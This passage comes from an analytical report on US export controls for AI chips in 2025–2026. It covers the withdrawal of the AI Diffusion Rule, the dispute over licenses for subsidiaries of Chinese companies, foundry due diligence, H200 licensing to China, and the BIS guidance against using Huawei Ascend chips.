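For a shipment like the one to Malaysia, Baker McKenzie's view is probably more realistic. A company facing a penalty could cite the press release, BIS's consistent practice afterward, and the November 2026 rule, in which BIS described the AI Diffusion Rule as never enforced. Punishing a company for believing BIS would look unfair, and a judge might well agree. The defense is somewhat weaker for shipments after May 12, 2026, because from then on exporters could read in GAO's decision that the policy lacked a step it needed to take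 effect.

Companies that read the promise too broadly faced a greater danger. The promise had never covered license requirements older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so an exporter who violated those could not rely on Kessler's instruction. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* that confusion over how to apply the policy could have led to inadvertent violations.

BIS ended the conflict for new shipments when it removed the worldwide license requirement on November 19, 2026. But repealing a requirement does not normally excuse earlier violations. The five-year period for the last shipments made under the old text runs until November 2031.

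## The AI chip restrictions that stayed in force

Exporters who stopped following the AI Diffusion Rule on May 13, 2025 still had to obey the chip controls that BIS had built up since October 2022. Most of these were clear enough. But BIS had made one of them, the license requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, part of the AI Diffusion Rule, and a year later officials in Washington were arguing about whether that requirement was still in force.

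### What an exporter still needed

The table shows which restrictions applied to exporters when Commerce withdrew the rule. A "D:5 company" is one with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China.

| Item | Destination or buyer | What the exporter needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most powerful AI chips (3A090.a) and servers containing them | China, Macau and other D:5 countries | A license, with a presumption of denial |
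| Most powerful AI chips and servers containing them | Other countries in Groups D:1 and D:4, including the Gulf states | A license |
| Most powerful AI chips and servers containing them | D:5 companies anywhere else | A license according to BIS, though others disputed this |
| Most powerful AI chips and servers containing them | All other buyers | A license or exception on paper, which BIS did not enforce |
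| Less powerful AI chips (3A090.b) and servers containing them | D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries, Macau, and D:5 companies anywhere | A license, unless an exception applied |
| High-bandwidth memory (3A090.c) | China, Macau and other D:5 countries | A license, unless an exception applied |
| Nvidia's H20 chip | China | A license, under a government order to Nvidia |
| Logic chips made with 16- or 14-nanometer technology or finer | Customers of chip factories anywhere | Evidence that the chip was not a powerful AI chip, or else whatever license such a chip needed |
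| Most goods subject to the EAR | Companies on the Entity List | A license |

### The country controls of 2022 and 2023

BIS issued the first of these controls on October 7, 2022. It required a license to send advanced AI chips to China and restricted goods for supercomputers and advanced chip factories there. At first, the controls covered a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the connections on two products and sold them to Chinese customers as the A800 and H800. In October 2023, BIS replaced the connection test with limits based on TPP and performance density, which covered both chips.

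The 2023 rules kept the license requirement for all of China, as the National Law Review noted. BIS also extended it to Macau and to the countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from a few close partners such as Israel. Group D:1 lists countries that raise national security concerns, and D:4 lists those that raise missile technology concerns. *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*, a Bloomberg article by Hawkins, put the number of countries under these curbs at 45, including most of the Middle East.

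Selling H100s to a data center in Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates required a license before the AI Diffusion Rule and still required one after its withdrawal. This is why Gulf governments kept negotiating for licenses.

A buyer can easily avoid a country-based control by taking delivery in a country it doesn't cover. A Chinese cloud company could have ordered chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, which was in none of the three groups. BIS therefore added a requirement based on where the buyer is headquartered, and the later dispute was about this requirement.

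### Memory, listed companies and the H20

Few companies can make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) made this memory a separate controlled item. The entry covers memory stacks that can move more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter of their area. A Chinese company that had designed its own processor could otherwise have bought the memory abroad. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, saw the memory control as a way to prevent loopholes in the controls on advanced chips. The control did not come from the AI Diffusion Rule, so the rule's withdrawal did not put it in doubt.

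The Entity List, which restricts sales to named companies, also stayed in force. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese developers of AI chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. BIS also gave them a "footnote 4" designation, which applies a special version of the foreign direct product rule, so a factory in Taiwan needs a US license to send these companies chips they designed themselves.

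The restriction on the H20 was newer and narrower. Nvidia had designed this chip for China after the 2023 rules, and its rated speed is about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore

148 × 16 = 2,368

which is just below the 2,400 at which paragraph 3A090.b starts for a chip of its density. But the H20 has faster memory than the H100, which makes it a better chip for running finished AI models than its TPP suggests.

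In April 2025, the Trump administration imposed new restrictions on the AI chips of certain companies, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). It did not change the performance thresholds to cover these chips. BIS can impose such restrictions by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which says that the company needs a license for a particular product, destination or customer. The letter binds the company that receives it, and BIS doesn't have to publish it. A chip with the same performance from a company that had not received a letter could still have been outside the controls.

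### How BIS overwrote its own restriction

The trouble over Chinese subsidiaries came from where BIS put the requirement in the regulations. Section 742.6 of the EAR contains license requirements that depend on the item and its destination. Section 744.23 contains requirements that depend on who will use an item and for what. BIS moved the requirement from one to the other in January 2025 and did not move it back:

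1. In November 2023 a paragraph of § 744.23 began to require a license to sell AI chips to D:5 companies, wherever they were.
2. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule put a license requirement for every destination into § 742.6. This covered only the most powerful chips, so BIS took those chips out of the § 744.23 paragraph, where a separate requirement was now redundant.
3. In May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it left both sections as they were.

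In June 2025, a server maker with an order from a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia would have faced clearer regulations for less powerful chips than for more powerful ones. For H100 servers, the only general license requirement was the worldwide one in § 742.6, which BIS had just said it would not enforce. For servers with less powerful 3A090.b chips, the old paragraph in § 744.23 still applied.

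The country controls had the same defect, because the worldwide requirement had also replaced the list of country groups. But Hawkins reported that exporters generally understood that BIS would keep enforcing the country controls. BIS had said nothing, however, about Chinese customers elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) likewise traces the uncertainty to the move between sections.

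### The clarification of May 31, 2026

On Friday, May 29, 2026, an anonymous paper titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. Hawkins's sources said its writers were outside the administration. The paper argued that the United States now had no effective restrictions on Chinese companies' access to the most advanced AI chips. BIS responded that Sunday with the one-page *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

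In response to questions, BIS confirmed that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement for D:5 companies outside the countries already under control. It reasoned that the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, and that its promise of non-enforcement covered only what the rule had added. BIS would therefore enforce the worldwide requirement in § 742.6 against sales to D:5 companies, but not against sales to anyone else outside the older country groups.

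On June 17 BIS confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance covered computers and other products containing chips, as well as the chips themselves. This mattered because most buyers get their AI chips inside servers, which have their own entries on the control list.

Hawkins reported that Trump officials spent the week after the guidance arguing about what their policy had been. At least some believed that the decisions of May 2025 had made sales to Chinese subsidiaries in most countries legal until that Sunday. Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters reported that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, also thought there had been a loophole and said on social media that Chinese companies had "very likely" been buying the chips "at scale".

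A BIS official told Hawkins that the loophole had never existed and that shipping AI chips to Chinese firms without a license had violated the controls even before the guidance. A BIS spokesperson told Reuters that the guidance merely clarified requirements in place since 2023.

BIS has the better legal argument. GAO had found earlier that month that the text of the AI Diffusion Rule was still in effect, so the sales legally required a license regardless of what BIS had promised. The argument for a gap also implies that BIS had stopped enforcing everything that now rested on the worldwide requirement, including the destination control on H100s sent to China itself, and hardly anyone seems to have believed that. Kirkland & Ellis had told clients in May 2025 that the license requirement for Chinese subsidiaries continued, and some companies did apply for licenses to ship advanced Nvidia chips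 to the Chinese technology company Alibaba in Malaysia.

BIS's own January 2026 rule also provides some support for its position. In it, BIS said it would maintain a presumption of denial for sales to D:5 companies outside China, which makes little sense if those sales needed no license. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because BIS was describing how it would review applications under the existing text, which also required licenses for sales that BIS had openly decided to ignore.

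The critics have a stronger case on whether exporters had fair notice. In May 2025, Kessler gave an instruction not to enforce the rule, with no exception for parts that restated older law. BIS later said that it would not enforce the rule's "new compliance requirements", which is narrower than what the department had announced. A server maker who looked up the regulations in 2025 would have found no general requirement for this sale outside the provision that BIS had publicly said it would not enforce.

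The anonymous paper also claimed, without giving evidence, that in spring 2026 BIS had given a company a written opinion that it needed no license for such sales in most countries. The BIS official called this false. When asked whether BIS had confirmed the loophole in any other written communication, the official said the agency was reviewing its records. If such an opinion exists, a company that relied on it would have a good defense.

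### Whether Chinese subsidiaries bought the chips

A chip industry source told Freifeld and Potkin that exporters had shipped hundreds of thousands of chips through the opening. That would be enough for several of the biggest AI data centers of the time. But this is one anonymous person's estimate, and Hawkins wrote a few days later that it was unclear whether any such sales had taken place.

Nvidia dismissed the matter as a "social media story" and said its partners had always acted as though the loophole did not exist. A company official said Commerce had imposed a license requirement on Nvidia by letter, so the doubt about the regulations did not affect chips it shipped directly. Hawkins reported that AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in AI chips, was under similar controls. The doubt did affect companies that buy chips from Nvidia and AMD and resell them in servers.

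The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026), a Washington think tank that favors tighter controls, argued that the guidance suggested American firms had sold chips to Chinese firms illicitly. BIS had told data center operators that they could keep using their chips for now, which would hardly have been necessary if there were no such chips. This inference is reasonable, but BIS may also have included the statement as a precaution because it did not know what companies had sold. FDD also wrote that Commerce had partially suspended the controls in May 2025. The two claims are consistent only if Commerce had suspended enforcement but left the legal requirement in place.

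Members of Congress objected to letting the operators continue. At a House hearing in July 2026, the Republican Bill Huizenga pressed Kessler on why Chinese companies seemed able to keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips, its most advanced at the time, even if they had obtained them through smuggling or loopholes, according to the legislative news site Legis1. The guidance, however, covered only "bona fide" operators whose other activities were consistent with the EAR, which should exclude smugglers.

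BIS again described the license requirement for D:5 companies as existing law in the preamble to its November 2026 rule. That rule settled the matter for new sales. As of early December 2026, however, no court had reviewed BIS's position on sales between May 2025 and May 2026, and no published penalty had relied on it.

### The foundry due diligence rule

The same question arose about foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. They often can't tell what a chip is for or who will end up with it. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had this problem with a Chinese design firm called Sophgo. According to a letter of August 6, 2026, from the House Select Committee on China (2026), Sophgo ordered about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC as if for its own products. The chips ended up in AI processors made by Huawei, which was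 on the Entity List.

BIS wrote the foundry due diligence rule in response and published it on January 16, 2025, a day after the AI Diffusion Rule. It requires foundries to presume that any logic chip made with 16- or 14-nanometer technology or finer is a 3A090.a chip for data centers. A foundry can overcome the presumption if, for example, BIS has approved the chip's designer or a trusted packaging company attests that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. (The H100 has 80 billion.) For some customers, the foundry also has to fill in vetting forms and report to BIS every quarter. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* says the rule aims to keep controlled chips from slipping into Chinese supply chains "under false pretenses".

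But the rule only classifies the chip. Whether the foundry needs a license depends on where 3A090.a chips require one. In January 2025 they required one everywhere, so an unknown designer in Singapore would have had to pass the checks or wait while the foundry applied for a license. Without the worldwide requirement, the foundry could accept that the chip was 3A090.a and still ship it to Singapore without a license, unless the designer was a D:5 company, a fact that a front company is set up to hide.

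Saif Khan, who worked on both rules in the Biden administration, told Hawkins that the Trump administration had arguably nullified the due diligence rule in this way without rescinding it. Miller & Chevalier wrote that the rule remained in effect. Both may be right, since a presumption can remain in effect without having any consequence.

The BIS official also denied that this gap existed and said the bureau was considering further guidance, but it published none that addressed the point. In her July letter to Kessler, which the Senate Banking Committee released, Elizabeth Warren noted that BIS had first uploaded the June 17 answers under a file name beginning "fdd-faqs", apparently short for "foundry due diligence", and had later changed it. This suggests that someone at BIS had planned to cover foundries and then dropped the idea, though a file name is weak evidence.

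Republicans were worried too. At the July 14 hearing, Representative Young Kim asked Kessler about Chinese companies getting chips through overseas subsidiaries (Office of Rep. Young Kim, 2026). Kessler testified that a chipmaker that supplied a Chinese front company would be violating US controls. That follows from the May 31 guidance but doesn't answer the objection, because the due diligence rule was meant to make foundries find out who their customers were before shipping. Warren complained that Kessler had not confirmed that BIS was enforcing the license requirement behind the rule.

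The practical damage may have been small. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the Select Committee, wrote in the August letter that, to the committee's knowledge, foundries including TSMC had kept following the rule. TSMC had good reason to comply because it faced a possible $1 billion penalty over the Sophgo chips. Moolenaar worried that a foundry might later adopt the looser reading or use it as a defense. He proposed that BIS either issue guidance like that of May 31 or add a separate worldwide requirement for foundries to § 744.23. BIS revised the foundry rule in November 2026.

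### From the H20 to the H200

The administration changed its policy on chip sales to Chinese buyers in China several times in less than a year. It tightened the controls on the H20 in the spring of 2025, but by summer it had assured Nvidia that it would approve shipments and given AMD similar assurances, according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule*. The companies still needed licenses, but could now expect to get them.

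In August the two companies agreed to give the US Treasury 15 percent of their revenue from these sales (Bauerle Danzman 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). Trump had first asked for 20 percent. The arrangement was legally awkward because the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government from charging a fee for considering a license application.

One argument for the sales, which Republican senator Todd Young made to Semafor, was that blocking a chip as modest as the H20 could help Chinese chipmakers. That argument is harder to make for the H200, which Trump said on December 8, 2025 he would allow Nvidia to ship to China. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same processor, so its TPP is also about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20.

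BIS put the new policy into the regulations on January 15, 2026, in a rule published that day (Federal Register, 2026). A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X, the other example BIS gave, has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the TPP limit just above it. Nvidia's Blackwell data center chips are well over the limits.

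To get this review instead of a presumption of denial, the seller has to meet a long list of conditions:

- **Supply:** Sales to China must not delay any order from an American customer or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American users.
- **Volume:** The computing power sold to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of what the seller has shipped to American customers in the same product.
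- **Users:** The chips must not go to military or weapons users or to companies on the Entity List, and the buyer must have procedures to keep such users from reaching the chips remotely. The seller must also list any intended cloud customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- **Models:** A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on the weights of models trained on them to anyone whom the application did not name, unless BIS agrees.
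- **Testing:** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check a sample from every shipment, on American soil, before export.

The volume limit is generous, and it rises as American sales grow. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers when it applied, it could sell 500,000 to China. Those chips would total about 7.9 billion TPP, ten times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed an ordinary middle-tier country through 2027.

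BIS drafted parts of the rule loosely. In the preamble, it described the volume limit by the amount of product shipped, but in the regulation it used total processing performance (TPP). The two measures are equivalent for a single chip model. BIS also wrote in the summary that a chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, but the amended text doesn't include that condition.

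The new policy applied only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. Since TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, a seller would have to bring them to the United States for testing and export them from there. Reexports from other countries still faced a presumption of denial. So did sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, which BIS had long worried were a way around the controls. Alibaba, for example, could hope for a license to receive H200s in Hangzhou but not in Kuala Lumpur.

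BIS expected about 100 more license applications a year. Willkie's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) welcomed the certainty for this group of chips but noted that the rule did not fully replace the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS could still reject an application that met every condition.

BIS approved the export of far more chips than companies shipped. Kessler told the House committee in July 2026 that very few H200s had gone to China, although Legis1 put the value of the approved licenses at roughly $10 billion. By then the main obstacle was that Chinese authorities had not let the country's AI companies buy the chips, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026).

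### The suspended rule on affiliates

A license requirement for listed companies has the same weakness as one for countries, because a listed company can buy through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS wrote the Affiliates Rule, with its test of 50 percent direct or indirect ownership, to stop this. The Federal Register (2025) notice of the rule's suspension explains that BIS adds up the holdings of different listed parties. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a distributor in Vietnam and another owns 25 percent, the rule covers the distributor.

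The one-year suspension was part of a trade truce between the United States and China, and the restrictions were due to return on November 10, 2026. The day before, BIS postponed them again, until January 10, 2027, in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). It gave no reason for choosing two months.

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule makes less difference for AI chips than for other goods. A Chinese company's subsidiary already needs a license for AI chips because its parent is headquartered in China, whether or not the parent is on the Entity List. But the Affiliates Rule would also cover a joint venture in Malaysia that is half owned by a Chinese company on the Entity List, even though the venture might have no Chinese ultimate parent. The rule would also apply to chips below the 3A090 thresholds and the ordinary electronics that go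 into a data center. Until the suspension ends, a seller of those goods has to check whether the buyer itself is on the list, but a listed owner does not automatically trigger a license requirement.

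## The guidance on Huawei Ascend chips

The controls described so far limit which chips Chinese buyers can get. On May 13, 2025, BIS also addressed chips that China makes itself. Its three-page *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warned companies in every country that they could break US law by using Huawei's Ascend processors, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips.

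BIS based the guidance on an existing prohibition, General Prohibition 10, and on its beliefs about how Chinese companies design and manufacture AI chips. In *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025), Lichtenbaum, a lawyer in private practice who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, saw the aim as deterring American and foreign companies from using advanced Chinese chips in place of American-designed ones.

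### How a Chinese chip comes under a US ban

The argument has five steps, and BIS puts most of them as probabilities:

1. Ascend chips are powerful enough to meet the thresholds of ECCN 3A090.
2. Their makers probably designed them with US software, or produced them on equipment that is itself a product of US technology.
3. The foreign direct product rule therefore probably makes them subject to the EAR, even if no American company ever touched them.
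4. The companies that made them therefore probably needed US licenses, and unless they had those licenses they probably broke the law.
5. General Prohibition 10 bars anyone who knows of such a violation from dealing in the chips afterward.

The second step does not depend on whether the factory got its machines legally. Chips that a Chinese plant makes today can be subject to the EAR even if the plant bought its American tools years before the 2022 controls.

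In the fourth step, BIS identified three activities that probably required a license: sending the design files to the factory, sending the finished chips back to the designer or on to a seller, and involving certain companies on the Entity List in production. If a required license was missing for any one of these, the chip was made or transferred in violation of US export controls.

For Huawei, the Entity List matters most. BIS put the company on the list in 2019 and a year later wrote a version of the foreign direct product rule for it, which applies to companies marked "footnote 1" on the list. That version has no performance threshold, so a chip made for Huawei with American tools would generally have needed a license even if it was too weak to fall under 3A090. The first step is therefore hardly necessary for an Ascend chip, though it matters for a Chinese designer that is not on the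 list.

The last step depends on knowledge, which the EAR defines to include awareness of a high probability. BIS used almost the same wording when it wrote that there was "a high probability" that producing these chips had required a license. Anyone who has read the document would find it hard to claim not to know. Lichtenbaum goes further and thinks BIS has effectively ensured that the knowledge requirement is met.

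BIS had used General Prohibition 10 this way once before. Until 2022, according to Lichtenbaum, it mostly came up when a company discovered that it had exported something illegally and reported itself. The company then could not do anything more with the item until BIS's enforcement office gave it a waiver. After Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia or Belarus in violation of the new controls, so a mechanic in a third country who repaired one of them could no longer claim not to have known about the violation.

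Lichtenbaum thinks the Ascend guidance follows the same logic as BIS's list of planes. The comparison is only partly apt, because BIS listed individual planes based on where they had flown but named whole models of chips. The presumption therefore covers every 910B, regardless of which factory made it or who sold it.

### The acts, the chips and the penalties

General Prohibition 10 covers almost anything a person can do with an item:

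- **Trade:** ordering, buying, selling, financing, lending or transferring it
- **Movement:** exporting, reexporting, transporting, forwarding or removing it
- **Possession:** using, storing, concealing or disposing of it
- **Support:** servicing it in any other way

BIS named three chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, but called the list illustrative. The presumption extends to any chip that meets the 3A090 parameters and comes from a company in China or another D:5 country. Huawei's next generation, the Ascend 950, reached the market only in 2026. Huawei has advertised about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for it, which would give it a TPP of 8,000, so the presumption should apply to it.

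The license exceptions available to some buyers of advanced chips do not apply here. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) explains that a restriction under General Prohibition 10 requires a separate waiver.

In one concession, BIS promised not to take enforcement action against anyone who obtains a chip solely to analyze or test it, for example by taking it apart. The promise covers finding out what an "individual" chip can do, so a cloud company that ran a rack of Ascend servers for three months to see whether its customers liked them probably could not rely on it.

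BIS listed imprisonment, fines and loss of export privileges among the penalties but gave no amounts. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million. The administrative penalty can reach $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

### A cloud company with an offer of Ascend servers

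Suppose a Chinese reseller offers 100 servers, each with eight Ascend 910B chips, to a Thai-owned cloud company in Thailand that has no American customers.

The company first has to find out whether the chip falls under 3A090. Published speeds for the 910B differ by version, but a common figure is 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore

320 × 16 = 5,120

which is a little above the 4,800 line for paragraph 3A090.a. A slower version rated at 280 trillion operations would have a TPP of 4,480, but this would not get it out of the entry. A data center chip of that power escapes both paragraphs only if its performance density is below 1.6. Its logic dies would then need an area of more than 2,800 square millimeters, over three times the largest die that a standard lithography machine can print in one piece.

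BIS advises a buyer in this position to first confirm with the supplier that US authorizations exist for both the production technology the designer sent to the factory and the chip the factory sent back. The reseller would have to ask Huawei for US licenses covering Huawei's own chips, and it is very unlikely to get them.

If the Thai company buys the servers anyway, it does so knowing there is a high probability that somebody broke the law in making them. If it decides not to ask, BIS can treat that as willful avoidance of the facts, which also counts as knowledge. If the servers cost $20 million, BIS could seek an administrative penalty of up to $40 million for the purchase alone.

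The company's bank would also be at risk for financing the chips, as would the shipping line for transporting them and the technicians for servicing them. They would violate the prohibition only if they knew enough about the chips, so a shipping line that believed it was carrying ordinary computers would not violate it.

Having bought Ascend servers in 2024 would not help a company much. The purchase might be safe because the company lacked the required knowledge at the time, but "use" is a separate act that it repeats every day. BIS gave existing owners no grace period to replace their chips. It was more generous to "bona fide" operators of data centers with Nvidia chips in its guidance of May 31, 2026.

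### "Anywhere in the world"

Commerce's original press release went further than the guidance it accompanied. It said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violates US export controls, according to Bloomberg's *China accuses US of undermining trade talks with warnings against Huawei chips* (2025). By May 16, Commerce had revised the release to say that the Bureau of Industry and Security is "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models.

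The original sentence misstated the law. Using an Ascend chip does not break General Prohibition 10 if the user has no knowledge of a violation or if the chip has the necessary authorizations. BIS was more careful from the start in the guidance itself, dated May 13, where it wrote that use of the chips "risks violating" export controls and "may" lead to enforcement.

The revision therefore made the press release match the guidance, which remained as strict as before. Deleting "anywhere in the world" did not narrow the guidance's geographic reach, because BIS still addressed it to "all persons and companies in the United States and abroad". The Chinese government noticed the change but still protested.

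Lawyers advised clients much as they would have under the first version. On May 19, Crowell & Moring said the guidance amounted to a ban on using, selling, financing or servicing the three named chips, by Americans or foreigners. In July, Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) described it as effectively requiring a license for any use of such chips.

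### What BIS presumes

The evidence behind the argument is strongest for Ascend processors that contain the silicon Sophgo ordered from TSMC, because the possible penalty against TSMC suggests that officials thought they could prove a violation.

For chips from Chinese factories, BIS has to infer more. The inference is still sound because advanced Chinese plants have relied heavily on American equipment, and one major piece is enough. It would fail only if Huawei could both design its chips without American software and have them made without American-derived tools. Huawei and its suppliers are working toward that, so the inference may get weaker with each generation of chips.

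There is also a gap between the fourth step and the fifth. A high probability that a license was necessary does not establish a high probability of a violation, because the maker might have had a license. BIS allows for this with the words "unless such authorization was obtained". It is slightly odd that BIS left this open, since it issues the licenses and could check its own files. A buyer cannot check, because BIS generally keeps license applications confidential. But BIS is unlikely to have published the warning if it had licensed the three chips, so a buyer can reasonably assume that it had not.

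The argument is weakest for lesser-known Chinese chip designers that are not on the Entity List. A buyer of their chips has to judge separately the chip's performance, the software used to design it, the equipment in the factory that made it, and whether a required license was missing. If these four conditions were independent and each was 90 percent likely, the chance that all four held would be about 66 percent. BIS has never said whether that counts as a "high" probability.

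BIS also did not write this presumption into the regulations, although it did so with the one in the foundry due diligence rule. A guidance document does not shift the burden of proof. In an administrative case, BIS would still have to show that a violation was more likely than not, and in a criminal case, prosecutors would have to prove a willful violation beyond reasonable doubt. Lichtenbaum thinks that a company could be liable if it cannot show that BIS authorized its Ascend chips. That would put the burden on the company, which may be what BIS wants.

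According to Lichtenbaum, BIS officials interpreted the guidance more broadly in conversation, telling industry groups that most activities with any connection to these chips would raise an issue under General Prohibition 10. Their examples were selling a part to another company that will build it into a server containing an Ascend chip, and updating software on a computer that uses such a chip, if the software supports the chip.

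The software example is plausible, because updating a chip's supporting software is a kind of servicing. The cooling fan example is much harder to defend, because the prohibition applies to dealings in the chip itself, and someone who sells a fan to a server maker is not buying, using or servicing the Ascend chip that ends up beside it. Lichtenbaum calls the legal basis unclear and asks BIS to put its interpretation in an official document.

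### How far US law reaches foreign buyers

If a Thai cloud company buys Chinese servers, the sale's only link to the United States may be an American machine in the factory that made the chips. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the guidance applies to foreigners whose only link to the United States is the foreign direct product rule. Many governments object to such claims of jurisdiction because they would let the United States regulate a sale between two other countries.

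US law claims jurisdiction over the chip itself. The chip is subject to the EAR because of how it was made, and it remains so wherever it goes, as an Nvidia chip does. A Thai court would not have to accept this reasoning, and the United States could not easily collect a fine from a company without American assets.

But BIS can still deny such a company export privileges or add it to the Entity List, either of which could cut off its supply of Nvidia chips and much other American technology. Listing requires only a finding that the company acts against US national security or foreign policy interests, not a violation of US law. Crowell & Moring, discussing the companion guidance on AI training, compares this power to a secondary sanction, which penalizes foreigners for dealing with someone the United States has targeted.

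The warning about Ascend chips is much stronger for some buyers than for others. A data center operator that already depends on Nvidia would risk its whole business for a few hundred Ascend chips. A buyer that cannot get Nvidia chips, or expects to lose access to them, risks less.

### Buyers inside China

As written, the guidance applies in China as it does in Thailand. BIS lists transfers of chips and design files within China as likely violations and made no exception for Chinese users.

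The guidance has not deterred Chinese companies from buying Ascend chips. Huawei put the first Ascend 950 chip on sale in China in March 2026. Alibaba and ByteDance were among the buyers, and DeepSeek was running its latest models on the new line, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026). In December, *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (Reuters, 2026) reported that big Chinese technology companies were moving money from Nvidia to domestic suppliers, partly because the US had tightened restrictions on remote access to Nvidia's chips.

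BIS could in theory punish any of these companies, but it has no means of collecting a fine in China. The companies also face a threat from Beijing. A week after the guidance came out, China's commerce ministry warned of legal consequences for anyone who helped carry out the US measures (Fortune, 2025). BIS could list the companies, but that would conflict with the administration's policy of considering H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. None of the main conditions BIS set for those sales in January 2026 required a buyer to give up its Ascend chips.

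In practice, then, the guidance is directed at Huawei's customers outside China.

### Malaysia's announcement and retraction

The guidance faced its first public test within a week. On May 19, 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said at a launch event that the country would be the first to run Ascend-powered servers "at national scale". Malaysia would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025). The Malaysian firm Skyvast was to run the system, which would also offer a model from DeepSeek.

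The plan was small. CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification* gave a processor budget of $60 million. That is $20,000 for each of the 3,000 units, so the units were probably single chips rather than whole servers. If they were 910Bs, their combined TPP would have been about 15.4 million, equal to that of roughly 970 H100s.

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, still responded to it on social media, writing that "the full Chinese stack is here" and that the administration was withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule "just in time". Sacks wanted to sell American chips widely so that countries like Malaysia would not turn to Huawei.

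On May 20, Teo's office retracted the remarks about Huawei without explanation. The trade ministry said the next day that the government had not developed, endorsed or coordinated the project, according to The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (2025). Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia, but Teo had said at the launch that Skyvast's first AI cloud was already running on eight of them, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack*. Either she was mistaken or the chips had come through a third party.

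The guidance may have prompted the retraction. The ministry promised to comply with export control laws and with "emerging guidance from global regulatory authorities", apparently a reference to the document BIS had published eight days earlier. But in the same statement, it reaffirmed Malaysia's sovereign right to make its own policies.

Malaysia also had other reasons to avoid a quarrel. Oracle and other American companies were planning large data centers there and wanted to import Nvidia chips for them. The administration was drafting new controls that might single out Malaysia over suspected diversion of chips to China. A public rebuke from the White House would probably have caused the Malaysian government some trouble even without the BIS guidance. The government withdrew only a minister's endorsement, and it was unclear at the time whether Skyvast went ahead privately.

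### Huawei's attempts to sell Ascend chips abroad

For more than a year afterward, Huawei failed to win customers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, according to Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026), a Portuguese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. In June 2026, the head of Huawei's cloud business in Latin America told Patrick that the company was studying whether to use its newest Ascend chips in the region, but gave no date.

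The guidance could have scared buyers away, but this record fits at least as well with the simpler explanation that Huawei had few chips to sell and they were not as good as Nvidia's. Pixel Magazine writes that Huawei could barely manufacture the 910C, and a Huawei executive said the 950 was still in the early stages of deployment in China. Because Chinese companies were eager to buy, Huawei had little reason to send scarce chips abroad except to establish a foothold.

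In August 2026, a tender document showed that Huawei had bid to build AI data centers for the Egyptian government. *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026) reports that the bid included 1,408 Ascend 950 chips for training models and 600 chips, either 950s or older 910Bs, for two clusters that would run finished models. Huawei promised to finish within twelve months. These chips would together have matched only a few hundred of Nvidia's best, but the order would have been the first confirmed export of Ascend chips to AI data centers outside China.

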